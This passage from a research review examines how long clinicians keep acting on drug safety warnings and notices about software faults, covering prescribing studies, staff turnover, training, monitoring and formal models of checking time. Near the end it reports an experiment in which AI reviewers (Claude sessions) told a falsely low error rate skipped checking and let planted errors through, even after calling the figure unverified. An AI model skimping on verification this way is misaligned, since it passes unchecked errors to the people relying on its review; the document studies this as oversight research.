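A warning can have a lasting effect without such a barrier. Georgi, Tesch and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of safety warnings for fluoroquinolones on prescribing behaviour*, studied prescriptions for pneumonia, sinusitis and flare-ups of chronic bronchitis in the German state of Saxony. Fluoroquinolones are a class of antibiotics that includes moxifloxacin and levofloxacin. In February 2008, a letter warned German doctors about liver failure and life-threatening skin reactions in patients taking moxifloxacin. A second letter, in January 2009, restricted its use, and a third, in September 2012, restricted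 levofloxacin in the same way.

The researchers used an algorithm to search the record for points where the level of prescribing shifted, rather than assuming that it changed on those dates. For moxifloxacin, the algorithm found a shift in early 2008 but none in 2009. For levofloxacin, it found a rise in 2008 and, for pneumonia and bronchitis, a fall in 2012. The table shows how often doctors chose three of the antibiotics as the first prescription for pneumonia.

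| Antibiotic | 2006–07 | 2009–10 | 2010–11 | 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moxifloxacin | 28.8% | 12.6% | 13.4% | 14.4% |
| Levofloxacin | 10.7% | 16.2% | 16.9% | 11.6% |
| Cefuroxime | 7.1% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 20.3% |

Five to six years after the first letter, moxifloxacin had regained only about two of the 16 percentage points it had lost, and almost nothing in bronchitis and sinusitis. The insurer had not restricted either drug, and outpatient doctors had no programme to control antibiotic use. This is the best evidence here that a warning's effect can last.

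But the effect could last without doctors staying vigilant, because those who had got used to prescribing cefuroxime could continue after forgetting why they had switched. Part of the fall in moxifloxacin prescribing was also a switch to levofloxacin, a closely related drug, whose gain by 2009–10 was about a third of moxifloxacin's loss. Cefuroxime was also not a first-line treatment in the national guidelines.

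The 2009 letter, unlike the 2008 one, had no detectable effect. Georgi and colleagues suggest this was because it came too soon after the first and contained little new about side effects. It may still have helped to prevent a rebound. The study can't show how long the 2008 letter would have worked alone, because nearly all of its "after" period also came after the 2009 letter.

### Antipsychotics for people with dementia

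In March 2004, a UK regulator sent all healthcare professionals a letter marked "urgent", advising them not to use risperidone or olanzapine for behavioural symptoms in older people with dementia because both drugs increased the risk of stroke. Both are newer, "second-generation" antipsychotics, as is quetiapine, which the letter did not mention. *Antipsychotic Prescribing to Patients Diagnosed with Dementia Without a Diagnosis of Psychosis* (Stocks, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2017) tracked prescriptions using the records of 111,346 patients. The table gives the study's estimates of the share of patients with a prescription in a given month.

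| Month | Risperidone | Quetiapine | Any second-generation drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 8.9% | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| June 2005 | 1.9% | 5.2% | 9.7% |
| March 2008 | 1.6% | 8.4% | 12.9% |
| August 2013 | 2.6% | 3.0% | 7.1% |

The effect faded for second-generation drugs as a group, whose prescribing was back to its old level within four years, but not for risperidone. Doctors had moved from risperidone to quetiapine, and later research found that quetiapine and the older antipsychotics carried similar risks.

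The letter therefore worked for the drugs it named, but patients remained exposed to the same danger. Like the Berlin trainees who had experienced missed alarms, doctors responded only to the fault they knew about. Researchers who tracked only the total would have concluded from its return to 12.9% that the warning had worn off. A hospital might then have sent a reminder about risperidone, which few of these patients were still taking.

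Prescribing showed no consistent pattern after later British measures. National guidelines in November 2006 had no immediate effect, but prescribing levelled off in 2007 and then declined. Stocks and colleagues think the guidelines may have worked slowly, though their only evidence is the timing. In March 2009, the regulator announced in an online bulletin that risperidone was now licensed for up to six weeks' treatment of severe aggression in Alzheimer's disease. Risperidone use began to rise about 11 months later, and by 2013 more patients were receiving it repeatedly for three months or longer.

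### What might make the effect last

Doctors are probably more likely to keep following a safety warning when they have another drug to prescribe. Doctors in Germany and Britain had other options, and the shift away from the drug named in the first warning lasted for years in both countries. Doctors treating overactive bladder had less choice when they learned in September 2015 that mirabegron was unsafe for people with severe uncontrolled high blood pressure. The main alternatives can cause confusion and other side effects, especially in older people.

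Moriarty, Razzaque and colleagues (2018), in *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England*, found no immediate change in mirabegron's share of bladder prescriptions across 7,408 practices after the warning. The share had been growing by 0.29 percentage points a month, and its monthly growth then slowed by 0.04 points. After 18 months, the share was about two-thirds of a point lower than it would have been on the earlier trend. The lack of a good substitute may explain why the change was small, but the warning also applied to only a small group of patients, whom the data did not identify.

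Larger practices and those in deprived areas were less likely to cut back prescribing. Moriarty and colleagues suggest that they had less capacity to review their patients' drugs, which would fit the claim that workload reduces checking. But only 1.8% of practices showed a significant immediate decrease in prescribing and 1.9% a significant increase, about what chance would produce. The evidence for a change in trend is slightly better, with prescribing slowing in 7.1% of practices and speeding up in 4.5%.

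The effect of repeating a warning is harder to assess. According to Pozuelo and colleagues, prescribers are usually cautious after a warning but become less so over time, and regulators sometimes need several alerts to reduce use of a drug as far as they intended. Pozuelo and colleagues also list the extra work a warning creates for prescribers among the likely influences on their response. But regulators tend to repeat a warning when the first has failed or new evidence appears, so repeated warnings differ from single ones in other ways. None of these studies randomly assigned some doctors to receive a reminder.

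The evidence is better for building the warning into prescribing software. Vázquez-Mourelle, Carracedo-Martínez and Figueiras (2020), in *Impact of a health alert and its implementation on flutamide prescriptions*, studied a Spanish warning, accompanied by electronic alerts, about women's use of the prostate cancer drug flutamide. Public-sector prescriptions for women fell immediately by 34%, with no later change in trend to suggest that the effect faded. Doctors still overrode an estimated 13 of 30 alerts. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a 2025 review, found that alerts improved prescribing in 50 of 56 before-and-after or time-series studies but in only eight of 13 randomised trials. The weaker designs may therefore exaggerate the benefit.

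*How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a 2026 study of Irish general practitioners and pharmacists, recommends alerts that appear when a doctor is about to prescribe. With such an alert, the doctor need not remember a letter from two years ago. The study also recommends making clear whether hospitals or primary care should act on a warning.

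Some lasting changes in prescribing after a warning may have little to do with the warning. In July 2011, regulators in Australia and the UK warned that pioglitazone, a diabetes drug, might cause bladder cancer. *Pioglitazone use in Australia and the United Kingdom following drug safety advisories* (Kemp‐Casey, Mintzes and colleagues, 2022) compared use over the next 11 months with a projection of the earlier trend. Use was 17% lower than projected in Australia and 24% lower in the UK, and the gap was still widening.

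But a newer group of diabetes drugs, the gliptins, was spreading rapidly in both countries and would have displaced some pioglitazone anyway. The US regulator had also drawn attention to the cancer risk ten months earlier. In the UK, growth in pioglitazone use seemed to be levelling off six months before the warning, so extending the earlier trend in a straight line probably overstates how much would have been prescribed without it. A new drug can also hide the fading of a warning's effect, because prescriptions will stay low if doctors forget the warning just as a better drug arrives.

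### How often the effect fades

No systematic review among these sources gives the share of warnings whose effect faded. The closest figures come from *Impact of safety-related regulatory action on drug use in ambulatory care* (Piening, Reber and colleagues, 2012), which examined 58 warnings involving 46 drugs in the Netherlands. New use of the drug was lower in the short term after 28 warnings (48%), and 20 (34%) led to a long-term change.

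The share of the 28 short-term effects that faded could be anything from 29% (eight effects) upwards, because the summary figures don't show how many warnings had both short-term and long-term effects. The figure is eight only if every long-term change had also appeared in the short term, and some may have developed slowly, as seems to have happened after the British dementia guidelines. The researchers also used different statistical methods for the short and long term, and if the long-term method was worse at detecting changes, it would make some lasting effects seem to disappear.

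The figures do show that many warnings had no detectable effect in the first place. de Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, reached a similar conclusion from 60 publications about 31 European warnings. They scored outcomes by the share of analyses that showed a significant effect in the intended direction. Of 103 outcomes, 30 scored high, 28 intermediate and 24 low, and they could not score the other 21. Warnings about more serious harms did no better. The scores don't measure how long a warning's effect lasted.

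### Warnings that ask doctors to look at the patient

Some warnings recommend something closer to checking, such as ordering extra tests or looking for a condition that makes the drug dangerous. Of the 86 sets of results that de Vries and colleagues collected, only six measured such monitoring, while 68 measured prescribing. One of the six came from a German study of flupirtine, a painkiller that can cause liver failure. Doctors adjusted their prescribing in line with the new dosing advice, but the study found no significant improvement in the monitoring that the warning also recommended.

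Warnings about particular groups of patients have often reduced the drug's use among other patients too. The UK regulator advised special care with pioglitazone in elderly people, but use fell by 23% among those aged 65 and over and by 26% among younger people. Kemp-Casey and colleagues point out that the regulator had left this caution out of the section of advice for health professionals, so many doctors may have missed it.

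In Germany, the later fluoroquinolone letters added irregular heart rhythms to the list of side effects. Georgi and colleagues found no significant evidence that doctors became more careful with patients who already had such a condition. There were too few of these patients for a firm conclusion, but for moxifloxacin in pneumonia the 95% interval runs from a 15% reduction to a 2% increase, so a large effect is unlikely. Doctors could avoid moxifloxacin by changing a habit once, but to protect these patients in particular they would have had to consider heart history every time they prescribed.

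## Hospital staff working around known software faults

If a hospital can't repair a software fault, its staff have to guard against it in every case it might affect. This resembles checking an AI's recommendations more than switching to a safer drug does. The evidence is about electronic records and rule-based reminders, and much of it is from interviews and case reports.

In *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 clinicians and 10 people who supported the electronic record system at three Sydney hospitals. The hospitals had used the same commercial system for between two and 14 years. The researchers asked about "system-related errors", meaning errors that were unlikely or impossible with paper charts, such as picking the wrong dose from a drop-down menu. Some of these errors come from software defects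 and others from a design that makes mistakes easy.

### How staff found errors and what happened next

According to the interviewees, front-line clinicians found most of the errors. Pharmacists noticed them when reviewing a patient's medicines, and nurses when checking an order before giving a drug. This was difficult for nurses because they had to work out from the record what the doctor had meant to prescribe. Clinicians then told the informatics team or filed an incident report, and the team searched the records for a pattern. One informatics pharmacist said that the team relied on clinicians to report errors because nothing in the system alerted it to them.

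Kinlay and colleagues cite an earlier audit suggesting that clinicians miss most of these errors. In *The safety of electronic prescribing*, Westbrook, Baysari and colleagues (2013) had independent pharmacists review the charts from 629 admissions at two Sydney hospitals. The reviewers found 493 system-related prescribing errors. Hospital staff had already detected 66 of these (13%). The hospitals' own pharmacists had caught 34 of the 66, although they visited the wards only during business hours on weekdays.

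The 13% may be too low. The auditors reviewed charts every day, so staff might have caught some errors later, and corrections counted only if they showed in the record. More than a quarter of the errors concerned timing, and staff may have noticed some of these without correcting them. But staff also failed to detect eight of the 11 errors that the researchers rated as potentially serious.

When the Sydney informatics team confirmed a problem, it changed the software if it could. For example, it added an alert after some patients received two blood thinners because the prescribing screen did not show their current medicines. Other problems were built into the vendor's system, and the hospitals could only teach staff to work around them. One pharmacist said they had trained nurses and pharmacists to be "on a particular lookout" for certain prescribing errors.

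Some interviewees said that errors could increase again when doctors who knew the system well took shortcuts, such as copying medicines from a previous admission without asking the patient whether the list was still correct. They said errors also increased when new people arrived, because, in one pharmacist's words, "they then don't know the messages that have been sent out last year". Other interviewees thought that errors decreased as users became familiar with the system.

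Kinlay and colleagues did not measure error rates, so their interviews can't show which of these effects is strongest. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors* (2024), Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues measured error rates at an Australian children's hospital that introduced electronic prescribing in 2016. The rate of technology-related errors that could cause at least moderate harm was 1.49 per 100 orders at first, 0.87 a year later and 1.11 after four years.

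The fall in the first year was statistically significant, but by the fourth year the rate was no longer significantly below its starting level. This looks like the resurgence that the interviewees described. However, chance could explain the increase of about 28% between the first and fourth years. The published counts imply a 95% interval from a 4% decrease to a 71% increase, even before allowing for errors that cluster in the same patients.

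### Losing a warning through staff turnover

A ward can become less vigilant even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose a hospital tells everyone on a ward about a fault. Staff who received the message check for the fault in 80% of relevant cases, and those who didn't check in 20%. If 5% of the staff leave each month and nobody tells their replacements, the share of cases checked after t months is

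0.80 × 0.95^t + 0.20 × (1 − 0.95^t)

This figure falls to 52% after one year and 38% after two, although everyone who read the message still checks as often as on the first day. If a whole group of junior doctors changes jobs on the same date, the figure will drop all at once.

Average checking on a ward can fall because new staff never received the message about the fault, and a hospital that knew only the average could easily mistake this for forgetting. It could find out by comparing staff who received the message with those who arrived later. If the first group checks as much as ever, the hospital needs to tell newcomers about the fault, and retraining those who attended the original course will achieve little. Region-wide prescribing records have the same ambiguity, because some of the doctors prescribing years after a warning had not yet qualified when it came out.

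Some evidence from other workplaces suggests that turnover matters more than individual decline. David and Brachet (2011), in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, tracked individual paramedics on ambulance calls in Mississippi over 15 years. Ambulance companies lost about twice as much experience through turnover as through the decay of individuals' skills. But paramedics built these skills through practice, and a newcomer can't acquire them by reading an email. Ambulance companies also have high turnover, so the ratio may be different in hospitals.

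New employees also seem more vulnerable to phishing, in which an attacker sends a deceptive email. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a year of simulated attacks on an organisation with more than 1,300 employees. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of those who fell for the emails. A new employee was therefore at least three times as likely to be fooled as a longer-serving colleague, though unfamiliarity with the organisation's normal emails may explain some of the difference.

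### A thyroid reminder that failed for three years

Staff can work around a fault only if somebody has noticed it. Wright, Hickman and colleagues investigated four faults in the reminders sent to doctors at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston (*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, 2016). One involved amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug that can disrupt the thyroid. If a patient had taken it for at least a year and had not had a thyroid test in the past year, the software reminded the doctor to order one.

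In November 2009, amiodarone's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but nobody updated the reminder, which kept looking for 40. Patients already taking the drug kept the old code, so their doctors still received reminders. New patients had the new code, but they would not have triggered a reminder in their first year anyway, so the fault had no visible effect for a year.

The number of reminders then fell gradually as patients with the old code stopped taking the drug and others started. In February 2013, one of the researchers was demonstrating the software when the reminder failed to appear for several test patients. The hospital fixed the fault the next day. By then, doctors had received 23,519 reminders, about 71% of the number the researchers would have expected. The 9,774 missing reminders affected a smaller number of patients, because the software could show the same reminder several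 times for one patient.

Most of the reminders still appeared, so doctors had little reason to think anything was wrong. To notice the fault, a doctor would have had to remember without the reminder that a particular patient was due for a thyroid test.

| Fault | Duration | Estimated effect | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No thyroid reminder for newer amiodarone patients | 39 months | 9,774 too few reminders | A researcher, by chance |
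| No reminder to test two-year-olds for lead | 850 days | 176,708 too few | Researchers, after it had ended |
| Wrong reminders after a software upgrade | A few days | 859,182 too many | Many users, immediately |
| Reminders to prescribe aspirin or similar drugs to patients already taking them | 19 days | 69,592 too many | Users, almost immediately |

Users quickly reported unnecessary reminders, such as advice to order a mammogram for a two-month-old boy, but were much less likely to report missing ones. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe a similar pattern in nine later cases. Comments that users left when overriding unnecessary alerts, such as "cyclosporine is eye drops!", revealed three faults. By contrast, the researchers discovered one missing alert only because one of them saw a Facebook advertisement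 for a new nasal spray and wondered whether the software would mistake it for a drug that helps people stop smoking.

In the 2016 investigation, users often knew about malfunctions that surprised the hospital's safety leaders and software developers. A fault can therefore be common knowledge on a ward even though nobody has sent a notification, and newcomers then have to learn about it from colleagues.

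The Boston researchers also surveyed chief medical information officers, who are responsible for clinical software. Of the 29 who replied, 27 said their organisation had experienced at least one malfunction. Users' reports had revealed malfunctions at 24 sites, and ongoing testing had revealed them at nine. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the responses suggest that many hospitals depend on clinicians to notice faults.

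### Notices and repeated training

A hospital's options for handling a known fault differ in how much clinicians must remember and in whether patients stay protected when new staff arrive.

| Response | What clinicians must remember | Does it cover new staff? |
|---|---|---|
| One-off notice | The fault and how to check for it | No |
| Repeated training | The same, until the next session | Once they have attended |
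| Prompt at the point of use | Nothing, if they read the prompt | Yes |
| Software fix | Nothing | Yes |
| Switching the tool off | How to work without it | Only if they have learned how |
| Central monitoring | Nothing while it looks for faults | Yes |
| Planted test errors | That the tool can be wrong | Once they have been tested |

A one-off notice takes little effort to send, but it relies most on clinicians' memory. None of these studies measured how long staff kept checking after a notice about a software fault. The closest evidence comes from drug warnings, whose effects sometimes last for years, but mainly when doctors can switch to another drug.

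A fault notice may also increase clinicians' legal risk. Prictor (2022), in *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, argues that if a clinician in Australia harmed a patient by following faulty software, a court would ask whether the clinician knew, or should have known, to cross-check its advice. A notice would probably make it easier to prove that the clinician did, even if the hospital had given them no extra time to check.

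The evidence for training is better, although the studies are small. *Computer‐based simulation to reduce EHR‐related chemotherapy ordering errors* (Wyatt, Freedman and colleagues, 2020) describes training at the Mayo Clinic on ten known hazards in the software for ordering children's cancer drugs, none of which the hospital could easily fix. Eight clinicians ordered drugs for simulated patients and avoided an average of 5.5 of the ten hazards, despite having had the system for about a year and a half. The researchers showed them what they had missed, sent each a summary and held a group session. About three months later, the clinicians repeated the same scenarios and avoided an average of 7.4 hazards.

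This is the most direct evidence here that clinicians can remember particular software faults for months. However, the study had no untrained group for comparison, and remembering a scenario is easier than spotting the same hazard in a new patient.

Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, avoided the second problem by using a different case for the repeat test. They gave trainee doctors ten minutes to review a simulated intensive-care record containing 14 safety problems, such as a wrong antibiotic dose, and then explained what the trainees had missed. The 25 trainees who took the test twice found 40% of the problems the first time and 63% the second, usually more than four weeks later. The most senior first-time participants found only 49%, so extra clinical experience probably doesn't explain the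 whole improvement.

In both studies, participants knew they were being tested. The results therefore show that training improved their ability to find problems, but not that they would choose to look for them on a busy day.

### Prompts, software fixes and switching the tool off

Prompts at the point of use, such as the alerts that accompanied the successful Spanish warning about flutamide, don't rely on clinicians' memory. But clinicians can ignore them. Prictor cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored between 49% and 96% of drug interaction alerts. A prompt can also fail without anyone noticing, as the thyroid reminder did. Software can instead require doctors to record their own judgement before they see the advice, but this did not help the physicians who used the failing heart-sound AI.

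Fixing the software is the best response when it is possible. Prictor describes a Korean hospital where a tool designed to prevent dangerously high doses let nine through because of a programming error. Researchers found no more after the hospital corrected the error. But repairs are often slow or impossible, and Kinlay and colleagues' interviewees warned that changing the software could create new errors. When Raban and colleagues tested the system at the children's hospital five years after its introduction, it had safeguards against only 33% of the technology-related errors they had found.

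Switching the tool off removes the fault but also the tool's benefits. In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed 49.1% of dangerous drugs without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with wrong ones. If a share q of the alerts is wrong, students would miss fewer dangerous drugs with the tool off only if

0.083 × (1 − q) + 0.778 × q > 0.491

which requires q to be above about 59%. This ignores the harm from false alarms, but it suggests that switching off a whole tool because of a rare fault would usually do more harm than good. It may be better to disable only the faulty part. For example, a hospital whose X-ray tool misses small pneumothoraces could hide its verdict on pneumothorax and keep the rest.

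Switching a tool off may also become harder over time. Interviewees in Sydney said some younger staff struggled with paper charts when the electronic system was down.

### Central monitoring and planted errors

A hospital can have a central team track an AI tool's performance across all patients, rather than rely on each clinician to notice that the tool is failing. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight and recommend it alongside real-time oversight, in which a person such as a radiologist corrects individual outputs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They propose regular statistical tests of whether a tool's accuracy has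 fallen by more than an acceptable amount.

Their paper argues for monitoring but doesn't test whether it protects patients. The Boston investigation offers some practical support, because the researchers found the lead-test fault by graphing how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders had appeared. If someone had been watching such a graph in 2009, the hospital could have found the fault within weeks.

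If an X-ray tool produced the usual number of "normal" verdicts but gave some of them to the wrong patients, counting its outputs would not reveal the fault. To detect it, the hospital needs the correct diagnoses, which Dolin and colleagues acknowledge are often delayed, expensive or unavailable. If the hospital treats the doctor's final report as the correct answer, it will count an error as a success whenever the doctor wrongly agrees with the tool. Once a central team has found a fault, the hospital still has to fix it, disable the tool or ask clinicians to work around it.

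*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly altering an AI's output to test whether users notice errors. For example, a hospital could insert a mistake into an AI-drafted reply to a patient's email and check whether the doctor corrects it before sending. Someone must be ready to stop the email if the doctor misses the mistake. The hospital would first warn doctors who fail the test and later, if necessary, train them. If the problem were widespread, the hospital might remove the AI.

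Hunter and colleagues recognise that drills could harm patients, make staff anxious or lead them to reject good advice. If the risks are too high, they suggest running the drills in a training environment. They have not tested the proposal, but the Berlin simulator experiments give some reason to think it could work. Students who had seen an aid fail checked it more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. The experiments also suggest that hospitals should plant several kinds of error, because students who had experienced missed alarms were no better at catching wrong diagnoses.

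Many companies run a similar exercise, sending employees fake phishing emails, but the results conflict. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, employees' susceptibility fell by 52% within six to eight months, but the whole workforce was tested, so there was no comparison group. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a large field study, found that offering voluntary training to employees who failed a test did not make them better at detecting later phishing emails and may have made them worse.

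*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) offers a possible explanation. It found that the tests work by periodically reminding employees of the threat, and that few employees read the training material. If the same is true of clinicians, a hospital would have to continue the drills for as long as the fault remained. Clinicians might also respond less than office workers do, because examining a patient's X-ray to check an AI's diagnosis takes longer than deleting a suspicious email.

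## Models that predict how long people check

If a hospital relies on clinicians to guard against a known fault, it needs to know how long they will keep checking. Nobody appears to have measured this directly, but researchers have built formal models of how much people check and why they stop. Such models can show how trust, workload and time might combine, and which assumptions a prediction depends on, but they can't replace measurements.

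### How much checking is worth the time

*Counting the Bandages* treats checking as a search. Someone looks through an AI's output for an error that may or may not be there. The longer they look, the more likely they are to find it, but each extra second adds less than the one before. If there is an error, the probability of finding it within s seconds is

1 − e^(−a·s)

where a is the speed of the search. With a = 0.05, finding an error takes 20 seconds on average, and someone who looks for 14 seconds has an even chance. The curve comes from a 1946 US Navy report on search, and describes a person who looks steadily with no idea where the target is.

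Suppose a doctor believes that the AI is wrong in a share q of cases. Each second of checking costs c, and an error that escapes costs L more than one that the doctor catches and repairs. The expected cost of checking for s seconds is

c·s + q·L·e^(−a·s)

The first term is the cost of the doctor's time and the second is the expected harm from errors that get through. Another second of checking costs c and reduces the expected harm by a·q·L·e^(−a·s). The doctor should continue until these are equal, which gives

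s = (1/a) · ln(a·q·L / c)

If q is no higher than c/(a·L), even the first second costs more than it saves, so the best checking time is zero.

In the formula, trust affects q, because doctors who trust the AI more believe it is wrong less often. Workload affects c, because on a busy day the time spent checking is taken from other patients.

### An example with invented numbers

In this example, a = 0.05, L = 10,000 and c = 1, so a missed error counts as much as losing 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of the doctor's time. The AI's actual error rate is 5%.

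| Believed error rate | Cost per second | Checking time | Escaped errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (correct) | 1 | 64 seconds | 0.2% |
| 5% (correct) | 2 | 51 seconds | 0.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 32 seconds | 1% |
| 1% | 2 | 18 seconds | 2% |

In the model, doubling the value placed on a doctor's time shortens the check by 14 seconds, whatever error rate the doctor expects from the AI. This cuts the check by 22% for a doctor who knows the true error rate and by 43% for one who trusts the AI too much. The rate of escaped errors rises by 0.2 percentage points for the first doctor and 1 point for the second. The model therefore predicts that a heavy workload is most harmful when doctors trust the AI too much, but no study of clinicians seems to have tested this.

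The prediction changes if the extra work makes errors harder to find instead of making time scarcer. With a correct belief and c = 1, halving a raises the best checking time from 64 seconds to 101, and an error still goes undetected in 0.4% of cases. The prescribing experiment doesn't clearly fit this prediction, because students had no deadline but seem to have spent about a minute in the drug reference regardless of the scenario's length.

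### Checking less for good reasons and bad ones

For a doctor who knows the true error rate, the share of cases that end in an escaped error is

q · e^(−a·s) = c / (a·L)

In the example, errors reach patients in 0.2% of cases, and this share does not depend on the AI's error rate, q, as long as the doctors are still checking. If the vendor cut the error rate from 5% to 1%, and the doctors knew this, they should halve their checking time from 64 seconds to 32, and errors would still reach patients in 0.2% of cases. A better tool would save the doctors time but make patients no safer until its error rate fell below 0.2%, when the doctors should stop checking.

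A hospital that finds its doctors checking for 32 seconds needs to know the AI's error rate to judge whether that is too short. The reduction in checking is rational if the error rate has fallen to 1%, but if it is still 5%, the reduction is excessive and lets through five times as many errors.

Excessive trust can look like efficiency, because the time it saves is easy to measure. In the example, it saves 32 seconds per case but adds expected harm worth 80 seconds, for a net loss of 48. In general, if the true error rate is m times the believed one, and the doctor still checks a little, the net loss is

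(c/a) · (m − 1 − ln m)

Excessive suspicion leads to a smaller loss. A doctor who believed that the AI was wrong in 25% of cases would check for 97 seconds, at a net loss of 16.

The same reasoning suggests how much experience would justify giving up checking. A doctor who has checked k cases and found no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/k. The doctor in the opening example may have seen 400 correct readings since the warning about the X-ray tool, which would at best put the error rate below 0.75%. Under the assumptions used here, giving up checking would require an error rate below 0.2%. To establish that, the doctor would need to check about 1,500 cases properly and find no errors.

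A doctor can also have rational grounds for checking less than the hospital would want. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model workers who choose how much to delegate to an AI and how much effort to put into checking it, while their institution judges them by results. In one illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which also gives the worker's effort only 30% of the weight the worker does. Even an unbiased worker may then delegate more and check less than the institution wants. In the model, a tiny difference in checking ability can also move a worker from careful delegation to delegating without any checks.

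In the checking-time formula, the loss a doctor feels from an error (L) and the value of the doctor's time (c) matter only as a ratio, L/c. A doctor who feels half the loss therefore checks as much as one whose time is twice as valuable. A notice about the true error rate won't change the behaviour of a doctor who already knows it, so the hospital would have to give that doctor more time or a greater stake in the outcome.

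### Adding the months after a notice

The formula has no place for time. To predict how checking fades, we have to assume something about how the believed error rate changes after a notice. Suppose that the notice raises it to the true 5% and that it then halves every 30 days:

q(t) = 0.05 × 2^(−t/30)

The 30 days are invented, and no published study appears to supply a real figure. Under this assumption, checking time falls by about 14 seconds every 30 days, while the number of escaped errors doubles. Checking stops when the believed rate reaches 0.2%, after

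t = 30 × log₂(0.05 / 0.002) ≈ 139 days

If c is doubled, checking stops at a believed rate of 0.4%, after about 109 days. Doubling the workload therefore ends checking exactly one half-life earlier. With a half-life of one year, checking would last more than four and a half years, so the prediction depends heavily on the half-life, which nobody knows.

The prediction also depends on the error rate doctors eventually come to believe in. They might return to their estimate from before the notice instead of gradually concluding that the tool never fails. If that estimate was 1%, their checking time would level off at 32 seconds and never fall to zero.

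A more serious problem is that doctors who check learn how often the tool is wrong. Suppose a doctor reads 20 X-rays a day with a tool that is wrong in 5% of cases. Checking each X-ray for 64 seconds would expose about one error a day, and a doctor who kept finding errors would be unlikely to think they were rare. The fading curve is more plausible for a fault that seldom occurs, or for errors that checking misses.

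### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* tested two of its predictions, that people check more when they believe errors are common and that excessive trust makes work faster but worse. The reviewers in the experiment were sessions of Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, rather than people.

Each reviewer received a short financial brief with figures for three companies. A smaller Claude model had drafted the briefs, some of which contained one deliberately planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts, and nine lookups were enough to check the whole brief. Its instructions set the time lost at 3 minutes per lookup and 10 hours per missed error, so checking everything was worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of drafts were wrong.

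When the reviewers knew the true error rate, they checked more on average as it rose, but in 96% of reviews they made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, they checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews, and from 10% upwards they checked everything in every review. The formula had predicted that the number of lookups would increase gradually with the error rate.

Some reviewers were told that 3% of drafts were wrong, when the true figure was 30%, to make them trust the drafts too much. In 29 of these 40 reviews, the reviewer looked nothing up, and a wrong figure remained in 22.5% of the briefs. No errors remained when reviewers knew the true rate. In a third version, reviewers were also told to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified. This made little difference. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

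If clinicians also checked everything or nothing, a notice could stop working overnight. Consider a doctor who either checks for 64 seconds, which catches 96% of errors, or doesn't check at all. With the costs in the earlier example, the full check is worthwhile while the believed error rate is above

64 / (0.96 × 10,000) ≈ 0.67%

With the invented half-life of 30 days, this doctor would check in full for 87 days and then stop. The average for a department could still decline smoothly if its doctors stopped on different days, so a gradual fall in the average would not show that any individual doctor was checking a little less each week.

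### Why the test does not settle the matter for clinicians

*Counting the Bandages* acknowledges that the experiment "says nothing directly about people". The reviewers were given the costs in their instructions and seem to have used them to calculate whether to check. At the 2% error rate, every review with no more than one lookup included a written comparison of the cost of checking and the expected cost of an error. Nobody gives doctors a figure for the harm of a missed pneumothorax, and a doctor at the end of a crowded clinic is unlikely to work one out.

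AI reviewers also corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed it, so they missed errors only when they didn't look. People often look and still miss the error, as many of the medical students and simulator operators did, but the formula assumes that anyone who looks for long enough will find any error.

We can relax that assumption by limiting the proportion of the AI's errors that a doctor can recognise, however long the check. We set the limit at 65% because, with the alerts off, 65% of the students who opened the relevant drug page avoided the dangerous drug. A doctor who knows the true error rate then does best to check for 56 seconds, close to the original 64, but about 2% of cases end in an escaped error instead of 0.2%. If the doctor believes that the error rate is 1%, the share of cases with an escaped error rises to 2.8%. Excessive trust still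 does harm, but the doctor could not have recognised most of the escaped errors.

The closest evidence from clinicians is in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), in which 28 healthcare professionals used an AI for breast cancer care. They trusted the AI more and relied on it too much when it displayed high confidence, but trusted it less and took longer over the diagnosis when it displayed low confidence. The direction of this effect matches the formula's prediction, though some of the extra time may have been hesitation rather than checking.

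Other experiments with people only partly fit the formula. In Berlin, students who had seen the aid fail checked it more thoroughly, as the formula predicts, but they did not check less as their trust recovered. In the 1992 flight simulation, people whose aid missed more malfunctions were no better at catching them, which fits the formula only if they had not noticed the difference. The pathologists' countdown can't test the formula because the researchers did not measure checking.

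### People who learn the truth only when they check

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people over 100 rounds. The error rate they believe the AI has changes with experience, rather than falling on a fixed schedule as in the time calculation above. In each round, a person does a task alone, accepts an AI's answer, or checks the AI's answer. Those who check learn how good the answer was. Those who accept it get a weaker signal, which is biased towards optimism because unchecked answers tend to look better than they are.

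People who stop checking also stop finding the errors that would make them start again, which could keep their trust too high. In the simulation, this effect was small on its own. With a poor AI, average trust ended at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 when people observed its quality by verifying, and at 0.53 when they did not.

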